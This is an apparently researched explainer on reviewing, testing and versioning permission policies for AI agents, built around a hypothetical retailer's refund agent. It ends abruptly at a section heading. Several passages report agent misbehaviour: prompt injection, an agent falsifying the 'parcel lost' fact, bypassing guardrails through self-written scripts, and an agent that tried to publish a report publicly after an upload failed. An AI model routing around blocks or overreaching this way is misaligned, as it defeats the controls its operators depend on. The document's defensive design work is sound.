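# Lifecycle controls for AI agent permission policies: review, testing, emergency overrides and expiry

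## What an agent permission policy is and why it has to be managed over time

An agent permission policy is a set of machine-enforced rules that specify which actions an AI agent may take, with which tools and on which data. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It reads a request, picks a function such as "issue refund" or "read file", fills in the details and sends off the resulting instruction, known as a tool call. The policy is kept outside the model, where a separate component called the enforcement point checks each tool call against it and allows or blocks the call.

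Companies have written access rules for employees and ordinary software for decades, and agent policies borrow most of their vocabulary from those rules. Products that enforce policies for agents are newer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made one available to all its customers in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and checks every request against the policies the gateway's owner has attached.

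A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle 600 refund requests a day. Version 7 of the agent's policy permits refunds under $500 and forbids changes to payout accounts, the accounts to which the retailer sends money. The retailer is preparing version 8, which raises the limit to $800 for lost parcels and, in response to a fraud, forbids refunds to gift cards.

### One refund, from message to decision

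Suppose a customer writes that a $420 jacket never arrived. The model behind the agent reads the message, looks up the order and proposes refunding $420 to the original card. No money has moved yet, because a model produces only text. An ordinary program around it, the orchestrator, turns that text into a tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that tool calls should be checked outside the agent, because a model can invent facts or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message (prompt injection), but it can act only through those calls. AWS sells such a check and has an interest in the conclusion. Still, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that a guardrail inside the agent's own code runs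 under the agent's authority, and that an agent that can write code can in principle bypass it.

The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the payment service and sends a policy engine a request with four parts. The documentation for Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, calls them the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action affects) and the context (other details, such as the amount). The engine returns Allow or Deny. If the call is allowed, the payment service receives it and pays out $420. Otherwise, the enforcement point blocks it, and the agent has to tell the customer that the payment was denied or hand the case to a person.

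This protects only the traffic that takes this route. If the agent can reach the payment service another way, for instance through a script it wrote itself, the policy does not control what it does there.

### How Cedar decides

In Cedar, slightly simplified, version 7 looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount < 500 };

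forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"change_payout_account",
  resource
);
```

The first rule lets the refund agent issue refunds below $500. The second bars everyone from changing a payout account. Cedar returns Deny if any `forbid` rule matches the request. If no `forbid` rule matches and at least one `permit` rule does, it returns Allow. If no rule matches, it returns Deny.

The $420 refund passes because the permission matches and no prohibition does. A $620 refund fails because no rule covers it, which is called default deny. A request to change a payout account fails because a prohibition matches, and it would fail even if permissions also matched. The two refusals look alike to the agent, but Cedar's response lists the rules that determined the outcome. For the $620 refund that list is empty, so a person reading the log can tell a deliberate ban from a case that nobody wrote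 a rule for.

The payout ban currently has no effect in version 7, because no rule permits the agent to change payout accounts. If a colleague later adds a broad permission to "update customer records", and those records turn out to include payout accounts, the ban will still block changes to them. A reader can understand a `forbid` rule without knowing which permissions exist now or will be added later.

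AWS states that it has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar denies requests by default, that prohibitions override permissions, and that the order of rules does not affect the result. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that presents the language, adds that the engine always terminates and always gives the same answer to the same request under the same policies. These strong guarantees about the engine do not ensure that the author wrote the right rule. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund requirement as "$500 or less" but implements it as `< 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500.

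Errors create a less obvious gap, because Cedar skips any rule that runs into one. Skipping a permission is harmless, since it leaves a refusal, but skipping a prohibition can let through a request that should have been blocked. Version 8's gift-card ban, for example, reads a field that names the refund's destination. If the payments team renames that field, the ban ends in an error and is skipped, and the permission lets a $300 refund to a gift card through. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request on any error but decided against it, because adding one faulty rule to 100 working ones could then halt the application. They leave it to the application to read the error report and refuse the request itself, which is probably the better setting for an agent that pays out money.

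The engine's answer also depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. The model can safely supply the amount in a refund call, because the service pays the same amount that the engine checks. But if the model also supplies "parcel lost", the condition for version 8's higher limit, a customer can qualify for the $800 limit by getting the model to report a loss that never happened. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual volume from IBM France that was not peer reviewed, points out that an agent that falsifies its context gets a verdict that is deterministic but false. Its remedy is to have a component other than the agent confirm the decisive facts. The retailer could use the carrier's tracking record for this.

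Finally, version 7 is applied to each call separately, so two $450 refunds on the same order both pass. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of ordinary access control, which can block a kind of action but ignores the agent's earlier actions. They suggest evaluating each proposed step against the agent's whole path so far. Rules like version 7's can do a little of this if the enforcement point adds history to the context, such as the total already refunded on the order.

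### Instructions, rules, credentials and approvals

Four things can each look like "the agent's limit", and people who run agents easily take one for another.

| | In the refund example | Enforced? | Ends by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | "Never refund $500 or more" in the agent's standing instructions | No | No |
| Policy rule | The permission for refunds under $500 | Yes, on every call that passes the enforcement point | Only if its author wrote in an end date |
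| Credential | The token with which the agent signs in to the payment service | Yes, by the service that receives it | Yes, if it has a lifetime; a static key has none |
| One-off human approval | A supervisor clears one odd-looking $450 refund | Only if some component holds the call until the answer comes | Yes, if it covers that call alone |

The instruction is the weakest of them. Microsoft, presenting its own specification for checks around agents, points out that a prompt instruction travels in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text. The instruction makes an agent less likely to overstep, which is useful, but it can't block a call that the model makes anyway.

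Services enforce credentials, but a credential mostly establishes identity. The same token lets an agent issue a $20 refund or a $20,000 one through the payment service. Microsoft gives the example of a token for the chat service Slack, which is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval, which looks like the safest of the four, as a step that a policy can call for. In their account, the main task is deciding when to call for it and what to show the reviewer. If a supervisor spent two minutes on each of the retailer's 600 daily requests, the day's approvals would take 20 hours. An approval also cannot override version 7's refusal of a $620 refund unless the retailer has built a way to do that. Cedar itself returns only Allow or Deny, whereas Microsoft's specification adds "warn" and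 "escalate".

The token or the approval therefore expires on its own, but the limit stays in place until someone changes it. A retailer can issue its agent a new token every hour, and the agent can use each one to exercise a permission that nobody has looked at for three years.

### The states of a policy version

Rules rarely expire on their own, so the organisation has to track which version is in force and how it came into force. A version's life can be divided into six states.

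| State | What the version does | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Nothing; its author can still edit it | Reviewers other than the author sign off on the exact text |
| Approved | Nothing yet; the text no longer changes | An operator loads it beside the version in force |
| Shadow | Evaluates live requests; the system logs its answers without acting on them | Someone examines the requests it would decide differently and accepts the differences |
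| Enforced | Its answers bind the agent | A newer version replaces it, or its end date passes |
| Superseded | Nothing; it stays on file | Nothing; its rules can return only in a new version |
| Expired | Nothing; its end date has passed without renewal | Nothing; its rules can return only in a new version |

An enforced version is superseded when someone replaces it, and it expires if no one acts before its end date. A fallback version must therefore be named in advance. Without one, default deny would block every refund once version 7 expired.

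Published schemes differ in how many stages they divide the lifecycle into. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) covers prompts, tools and models as well as policies, and moves each version through Draft, Validated, Approved, Released, Deprecated and Archived. Versions can only move forward, and each step requires an explicit decision. Goujon applies the same principle to rollback by restoring the old text under a new version number. If version 8 failed, the retailer would reinstate version 7's rules as version 9, and the record would still show the order of events.

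*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), which concerns patients' consent to the use of their health records rather than agents, uses three states: draft, active and inactive. A draft becomes active only after a check that it doesn't conflict with any active consent, and an active consent becomes inactive when the patient revokes it or it expires. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) takes a middle course between a fixed end date and no end date by limiting the number of days a published agent may go without re-evaluation. After that limit, the system runs the tests again, then restarts the count if the agent passes or demotes the agent if it fails. All of these are designs supported by arguments about logic and traceability, rather than by evidence that one set of states prevents more mistakes than another.

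Commercial products may not have all six states. AWS gives each policy one of two modes, ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The engine evaluates both kinds on every request but enforces only the ACTIVE ones, so LOG_ONLY corresponds to the shadow state. But ACTIVE is the default, and in AWS's walkthrough a new policy goes from "creating" to "active" as soon as it passes automatic validation. Validation checks the policy for errors, not whether a person has agreed to refunds of up to $800. On such a platform, the approved state exists only if the retailer requires approval before anyone runs the command.

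### Loosening and tightening

A loosening change allows something the policy used to refuse, such as version 8's higher limit for lost parcels. A tightening change refuses something the policy used to allow, such as version 8's gift-card ban.

If a retailer wrongly loosens a policy, it pays out money it may never get back, and the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because the people who benefit do not complain. Wrongly tightening a policy turns away customers with a fair claim, but they complain at once and the retailer can usually still pay them the next day. Goujon therefore requires two signatures before a policy is loosened. One authorised person can tighten a policy with immediate effect, with notice afterwards and ordinary review later, on the ground that a refusal by default "creates no new security risk". This difference matters more than it would in ordinary software, because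 a policy change needs no redeployment and alters the behaviour of every agent in its scope at once.

That reasoning is mostly right, but it applies to the call that the policy refuses and much less to what the agent does next. A program usually stops when it meets a refusal, whereas an agent may look for another way to finish the task. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. After the gift-card ban, for example, the refund agent might start issuing store credit to the same fraudsters through a different tool. Kaptein and colleagues do not try to establish how often this happens. The risk justifies watching a tightening change after release, but hardly justifies delaying an urgent one.

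The two can be hard to tell apart by eye. In an AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition so that the exception applies only if the order also exceeds 200 units. The new rule allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the new rule is longer and looks stricter. AWS's analysis tool compares the two versions mathematically and labels the new one "more permissive".

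### How a sound policy goes stale

The best-known official statement of the problem is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May 2026. In one scenario, a company lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alarms and the logs look legitimate, because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name.

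Nobody in this story changed the policy. The access it granted was too broad from the start, but it became dangerous later, as the agent's tools changed and other agents came to depend on it. A review at deployment could have caught the excess access but not the dependence, which did not exist yet.

The same document also warns that permission decisions can go stale over a much shorter period. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and stores the result, an attacker can use the old approval for actions the policy would now refuse. In its example, a support agent relies on stored decisions after an attacker has compromised a third-party scheduling component. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend sending every request to a central decision point when it is made.

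Checking each request afresh prevents stale decisions but not stale policies, because a gateway can still apply an obsolete limit 600 times a day. Only periodic review, end dates and replacement help with a stale policy. Both scenarios are the agencies' illustrations rather than real incidents, so they show how such a failure could happen but not how common it is. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent that pays out up to $500 at a time is hard to reconcile with that advice, which makes the controls around its policy more important.

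### What differs from a human's account

Much of this would also be true of an employee whose access rights accumulate over the years. But the agencies caution that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, for reasons that affect how often a policy needs attention.

Speed is the most obvious reason to manage an agent's permission policy over time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. If the retailer releases a faulty version of its policy on Friday evening and someone notices on Monday morning, the agent will have handled about 1,500 requests by then. Under version 7, the agent could in theory refund at most just under $300,000 a day. Version 8 would raise that maximum to about $480,000 if every customer could convincingly claim a lost parcel.

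Agents also vary from run to run. Given the same task twice, an agent may choose different tools, use them in a different order or pass them different arguments. Its past conduct is therefore a weaker guide to its future conduct than a person's would be. A clerk with permission to change payout details might go years without doing so, out of habit or common sense, and a manager could reasonably expect that to continue. An agent may use a permission for the first time because a customer phrased a message in a new way.

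The least familiar difference is that the holder of the permissions can change while the permissions stay the same. When the retailer moves its agent to a new model, rewrites the prompt or connects another tool, the account name and every line of version 7 stay the same, but the agent behaves differently. Quessadda-Vial's scheme handles this by recording which items depend on which. A change to a prompt marks the agent and workflow that use it as affected, and both need a fresh evaluation before they are trusted again, even if nothing has visibly failed. Under this scheme, the retailer would review the $500 limit on the day it swaps the model, regardless of when the next review is scheduled.

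## Drafting a policy

In the retailer's draft of version 8, the rules fit on half a page, but they need an accompanying record. Without one, a reviewer who sees `amount < 800` can't tell whether the limit is deliberate or a typing error, and whoever inherits the policy in two years can't tell whether anybody still needs that line.

### What a complete draft contains

| Part of the draft | Entry for version 8 |
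|---|---|
| Owner | The head of refunds, by name, and a deputy |
| Purpose | Settle lost-parcel claims under $800 without a supervisor; stop the gift-card fraud |
| Agent and tools covered | The refund agent; the tools `issue_refund` and `change_payout_account` |
| Reason for each permission | Refunds under $500: the agent's routine work. Lost parcels under $800: these customers now wait for a supervisor even when the carrier has confirmed the loss |
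| End date | January 31, 2027, after the holiday returns |
| Fallback version | Version 7's rules plus the gift-card ban |
| Tests it must pass | Nine sample requests, each with the answer the policy must give |

The owner is accountable for the policy but doesn't have to write it. Goujon assigns the writing to a "policy engineer" and the signing to two other roles. In the same model, someone who tightens access in a hurry can use only the controls already in the signed policy, so whoever drafts it has to include them. For version 8, the obvious control is a lower refund ceiling.

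The fallback needs careful thought. Version 7 allows refunds to gift cards, so although it seems the obvious choice, a retailer that reverted to it during the fraud would again allow the refunds it had just blocked.

The tests should cover the policy's boundaries. Version 8 must allow a $499 refund for a damaged item and a $799 refund for a lost parcel. It must refuse refunds of $500 for a damaged item, $800 for a lost parcel, and $620 when the carrier has reported nothing. It must also refuse a $50 refund to a gift card, a $700 refund to a gift card for a lost parcel, a $50 refund with no destination given, and any change to a payout account.

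A product may have no fields for most of this record. According to AWS's *CreatePolicy* reference page, storing a policy in AgentCore requires only a name and a Cedar statement. A free-text description is optional, and AWS suggests using it to note why the policy exists. The request has no field for an owner, an end date or a fallback. The name can't change later, so a rule called `RefundsUnder500` keeps that name even after someone changes the limit. AWS's *Policy Overview* lists date comparisons as unsupported in AgentCore's rules. On such a platform the end date is only a note, and a person or a scheduled job has to act on it. The retailer can keep the full record in a file beside the Cedar text, under the same version control.

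### Version 8 written out

```
// Routine refunds, as in version 7
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount < 500 };

// New: higher limit for lost parcels
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount < 800 &&
  context has carrier_status &&
  context.carrier_status == "lost"
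};

// New: no refunds to gift cards
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context has destination &&
  context.destination != "gift_card"
};

// Payout accounts, as in version 7
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"change_payout_account",
  resource
);
```

Amounts here are in whole dollars, but a real draft would count in cents or use Cedar's decimal type, because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. The second rule uses `< 800` to match the word "under" in version 7's "under $500", and the $800 test will raise the question of whether the managers meant "$800 or less".

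The gift-card ban uses `unless` so that it refuses every refund except one whose destination is present and isn't a gift card. With the more obvious wording, `when { context.destination == "gift_card" }`, Cedar skips the ban if the field is missing, which is the weakness described earlier. With `unless`, a renamed field stops all refunds, which the retailer will notice within minutes.

The agent platform from Redpanda, a data-streaming company, also uses Cedar but instead refuses the request when a ban runs into an error, according to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026). The same unguarded line could therefore allow a refund on one Cedar product and refuse it on another, whereas the guarded form behaves the same on both.

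An agent could still falsify `carrier_status`, because in the flow AWS documents, the gateway fills the context with the tool call's arguments, which the agent supplies. On that platform, the retailer might do better to build a second tool that looks up the tracking record itself before it pays, and to attach the $800 limit to that tool.

This draft still allows two $450 refunds on one order. AWS has since released Dogwood, a policy language for such cases. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood's rules can refer to what the agent has already done and that AgentCore supports the language. A cap on total refunds per order would be a sensible addition.

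### Writing the rules by hand

Version 8's author started from the task, listing the steps of a refund, finding the tool for each step, and allowing that tool with the narrowest arguments that still get the work done. The listing above omits read-only tools, as the version 7 listing did. An author who had actually left order lookup out of the policy would find out at the agent's first step, but wouldn't discover an unnecessary permission that way.

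Hand-written rules can also fail without an error message. If the payment service writes `giftcard` and the policy has `gift_card`, the ban is valid Cedar but never applies. Redpanda documents a subtler case. Its platform omits a field from the data when its value is false, so a rule that checks that the field exists before testing `enabled == false` saves without an error but never matches.

A permission can also widen after the author writes it. For example, permission for every "get" action would cover any resource type that later gains a "get" action. Redpanda won't save such a permission unless the author names the resource type. Its templates carry a similar risk, because editing a template changes every policy linked to it.

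*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assesses one system of tool rules and describes writing them by hand as error-prone, even when the policy author has a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions. Writing rules by hand is still probably the best starting point for an agent with one narrow job, because the author knows the tools and can give a reason for each rule. It is harder for a general assistant whose next task nobody can predict.

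### Learning the rules from logs

A policy author can also start from what the agent has done. *AgentGuardian* (2026) automates this by collecting an agent's runs on harmless inputs during a staging phase and deriving access rules from them. It also checks that later runs follow the expected sequence of steps.

An agent's past actions are a poor guide to the permissions it needs. If the refund agent has been opening each customer's whole purchase history to find one order, the log shows 600 such reads a day, and a policy learned from the log permits them. Worse, the logs from the months before version 8 include the fraudulent gift-card refunds. Unless someone has marked these as fraud, they look like any other refunds, and the learned policy would allow the payments that the retailer wants to stop.

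Rare actions cause the opposite problem because they may be missing from the logs. Suppose the agent needs a certain tool in one request out of 20,000, perhaps to reissue a refund that a bank has rejected. A month of logs holds about 18,000 requests. If these cases are independent, the chance that the tool never appears in the logs is 0.99995^18,000, or about 41 percent. If it never appears, the learned policy would refuse the call the first time a customer needed it.

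A policy generated from recorded runs also includes the agent's mistakes. *AgentGuardian* reports that with smaller models, planning errors entered the recorded runs, and the resulting policies were worse and caught fewer attacks. The paper names automatic policy generation as the main bottleneck of its approach. Logs are more useful for checking a draft that someone wrote based on the task. If the draft allows something the agent hasn't done in three months, or blocks a call it often makes, that rule needs a good reason.

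### Translating plain language into rules

AgentCore lets managers who can't write Cedar describe a policy in a plain sentence. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example "Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500". A language model turns the sentence into candidate Cedar rules, using the gateway's schema, which lists the available tools and their arguments.

The service then checks the candidates against that schema, so a rule can't refer to a field that no tool has. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that the service uses automated reasoning to find rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. It returns each candidate with its findings. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets*, a page from another vendor, lists the labels for these findings, including ALLOW_ALL, ALLOW_NONE and NOT_TRANSLATABLE.

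Judging by their names, these labels apply to policies that allow everything or nothing. They probably wouldn't apply to a draft in which someone typed an extra zero and raised the refund limit from $500 to $5,000. That draft would also fit the schema.

AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* advises authors to review generated rules and try them in log-only mode before using them in production. AgentCore deletes unused drafts after seven days, but a policy created from one is permanent. By default, it refuses to create a policy if the analysis finds a problem. Authors can turn off this block with `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, and AWS notes that the policy then only has to pass the schema checks.

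Many problems with a policy start with its wording. AWS warns against vague conditions like "when the amount is reasonable" and against mixing "and" with "or". Version 8 is an example of the second problem. A manager might write "allow refunds under $500 or under $800 and the parcel is lost", meaning that "lost" applies only to the higher limit. If the model applies it to both limits, the agent refuses refunds to every customer whose parcel arrived damaged.

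AWS's guide gives no accuracy figure for the translation. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on a similar task, translating help-desk requests into access changes, and found accuracy from 24.2 percent to 96.9 percent depending on the model. Larger models in the same family did better, and abstract requests caused more errors than simple ones. The strongest models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which is now well behind the best models, so current models may do better.

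Scores like these depend on how researchers mark the answers. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) argues that scoring by exact match with one annotator's rules understates quality, because different rules can express the same sentence. The researchers instead checked whether the rules matched each sentence's meaning, in a blind review of the output for 714 sentences.

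Its method also includes a check that the retailer could copy. A model translates each finished rule back into English, and a separate model call compares the result with the original sentence. Simple checks that use no model cover some cases the comparison can't detect, and a person reviews any rule that fails. If the misread sentence about lost parcels came back as "the agent may refund only lost parcels", a manager who has never seen Cedar would spot the mistake.

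Other projects work without the manager's sentence. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) derives Cedar rules from the agent's existing instructions, its tool definitions and written company policies. A deterministic checker looks for syntax errors, schema violations and contradictions, and the model revises its draft until the problems are gone. This can save work, but translating a vague instruction into valid Cedar doesn't clarify what the instruction meant.

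Testing whether a translated policy matches its author's intent requires a correct policy to compare it with. *AutoCedar* (2026) notes that existing collections of requirements don't include reference Cedar policies. Its developers built 200 cases by writing formal specifications, compiling them into Cedar and having a model restate them in ordinary language. Requirements made this way are probably tidier than those a manager would write in an email.

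### Having a model write rules for each task

Version 8 sets one boundary for all 600 daily requests, but the request about the missing $420 jacket requires only permission to refund $420 on one order. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The paper describes this approach as feasible but in need of more work before deployment.

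In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and evaluated a system in which a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules for that request alone. After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need updating, without seeing what the tool returned. If they might, it drafts new rules using the result. A solver, a program that can prove statements about all possible inputs, then compares the old and new rules. The update takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no calls that the old ones refused. Any other update needs approval.

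The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in emails, files and other data that an agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent on ASB, and the agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. In those runs, the researchers automatically approved every update that loosened the policy, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates reduced the success rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every update that loosened it, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

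Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled legitimate ones. Hand-written rules removed those failures because the people who wrote them could specify which tools to trust, and a retailer knows this about its own tools.

Progent fits a refund agent less well than one would expect from the numbers. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that attacks come from data the agent reads later. The refund agent's users are customers, but some customers are fraudsters, and the model would write the first policy from their messages. Progent can place fixed rules above the generated ones, and no generated rule can permit a call that a fixed rule forbids. The retailer could make version 8's bans and an $800 ceiling fixed rules, and let the model narrow the permissions further for each request.

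*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hidden instructions in a tool's output may cause Progent's update step to relax its limits. The solver detects such a change, but someone still has to refuse it. Attack rates also don't cover permissions that no benchmark attacker tried. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend that evaluations also examine which unauthorized effects remain possible.

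*ActGov* (2026) instead instructs the model to write rules that work across tasks, with no exceptions for individual test cases. The model may derive permissions only from trusted tasks. These constraints guard against rules that fit a benchmark but fail elsewhere, and they leave a reviewer with one policy to read instead of 600.

### What happens when users write their own rules

In the August preprint *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people without software backgrounds decide in advance what an agent may do. The analysis covered 113 US residents, recruited online, who supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands.

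The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven overreached, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three permission designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, a model that allowed eight actions and sent ten to the person.
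- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). That is roughly one extra unrequested action per person. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups.

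The rules explain much of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and users approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. The table gives the share of prompts people approved for each overreaching action.

| Overreaching action | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
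|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

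Rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time over the session once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much they had blocked.

The study covered only a single scripted day, with no real money or data at stake. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between rule writing and approving each action was still statistically reliable, but the difference between rule writing and the automated reviewer was not. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample showed a similar gap. The approval rates in the table are harder to compare, because rule writers saw only the actions they had marked "ask".

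The automated reviewer sent all seven overreaching actions to the user. The result therefore compares what people did under three arrangements and gives little evidence about whether models make better decisions than people. "Overreach" also covers actions that vary widely in seriousness. Calling the airport was outside the task, but most people in every group approved it, and some may have found it helpful.

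Rules about "spending money" also need a way to decide which tools spend money. Yan built a classifier in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and arguments. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, its full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0 percent, and its main label matched for 90.0 percent. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each category, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools the rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered that to 11 percent.

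Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The user study replaced the classifier with labels that Yan had checked in advance, so the classifier's errors can't explain the result. The classifier also ignores the details of each call, such as the amount of a refund.

### Why an "ask" rule postpones the decision

An "ask" rule sets who will decide and when, but not what they will decide. The user then has to answer in the middle of a task, with a specific offer in view. Yan's participants answered sample questions before the day began. In 56 cases, they answered "never" to an overreaching action that later reached them through an "ask" rule, and they approved 24 of those actions. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider, but the study can't show why they changed their minds.

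The clearest example is private information. None of the required actions involved it, so "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without blocking any required ones. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known when they set the rule that no required action would involve private information, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable. People may also have chosen "ask" because the four categories were broad. For example, "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass.

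Whoever drafts version 8 could fall into the same habit. Suppose the managers can't agree on lost parcels between $500 and $800, and the draft sends those cases to a supervisor. If the supervisor has only the customer's message and the carrier's status, they face the same question with less time to answer it. An "ask" rule makes more sense when the supervisor will have a fact that the drafter couldn't have, such as a delivery photo showing the wrong house. The draft should then name who answers, list what that person will see, and make refusal the default if nobody replies in time.

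## Reviewing and approving a change

The person who wrote version 8 knows what the rules are supposed to do, and so can easily miss it if they do something else. Someone else therefore has to read the draft before it takes effect. How many people must approve the change, and how long it can wait for them, depends largely on whether it loosens or tightens the policy.

### Who signs

Under Goujon's two-track rule, the policy engineer must propose any change that loosens the policy, and two people must sign it before it takes effect. One is the "intent architect", who sets the business goals and the limits of the agent's autonomy, and the other is the "policy auditor", who checks the policies and their application. Either signatory can tighten the policy at once without the other, but the change later needs a proper draft and both signatures.

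Nobody may be both engineer and auditor for the same policy, although one person may hold the two roles for unrelated policies if they declare it. Internal auditors periodically check that the roles are kept separate. At the retailer, the head of refunds could sign for the business and a risk manager could sign as auditor. Because they want different things, their two signatures would be a much stronger check than two from the same team under the same boss.

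A rule against publishing your own work is easy to skip if it is only written in a handbook. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling the documents that agents read, therefore has the server reject any attempt by authors to publish their own work, even if they are also reviewers. It also has an "ungoverned" mode in which one person can write and publish in a single step, so auditors should check which mode is on.

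Goujon's conceptual proposal comes without measurements, so it can't show whether two signatures catch more mistakes than one, or how many days they cost.

### When a refusal does harm

The fast track depends on Goujon's premise that a default refusal creates no new security risk. This premise mostly holds for a single refund, which the retailer can still pay later, but it holds less well for a call in the middle of a sequence.

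Suppose a customer agrees to take a gift-card refund instead of a replacement parcel. The agent cancels the replacement, but the gift-card ban takes effect before the agent can issue the refund, so the customer gets neither the parcel nor the refund. Similarly, if a policy change blocked the second call of a two-call bank transfer, money could leave one account without reaching the other.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that an action should go through only if the policy decision behind it is still justified when the action is carried out. This is the right rule for stopping fraudsters, but it would also leave some honest customers' requests half finished. The retailer therefore needs a way to finish or undo work the agent has already started, such as a queue of interrupted cases for a person to settle.

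Security updates are a harder case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs patches on company computers and has broad write access to their files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Banning the agent from deleting logs would do much less damage than removing its write access. Removing write access would protect the remaining logs, but it would also stop the patches and leave the computers exposed to the flaws the patches were meant to fix.

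Some evidence also supports the worry that a blocked agent will look for another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes a case where the agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive because the upload failed. The agent then decided to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but a separate check stopped it. This was a failed upload rather than a refusal, but an agent could respond to a refusal in the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

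Because of these cases, "no new security risk" should read "usually less risk". They don't justify requiring two signatures for every change that tightens permissions, because a fraud continues while people look for the second signatory. Whoever makes the change should consider what the agent might be doing when the change takes effect. For agents that move money in several steps or maintain security, it would be better to work out in advance which permissions can be removed safely.

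Goujon would also track how often the policy refuses legitimate actions, with a general design target of under 0.5 percent and an allowance of up to 2 percent for administrative work. For the retailer, the general target would mean at most about three wrongly refused customers a day.

### Two routes for version 8

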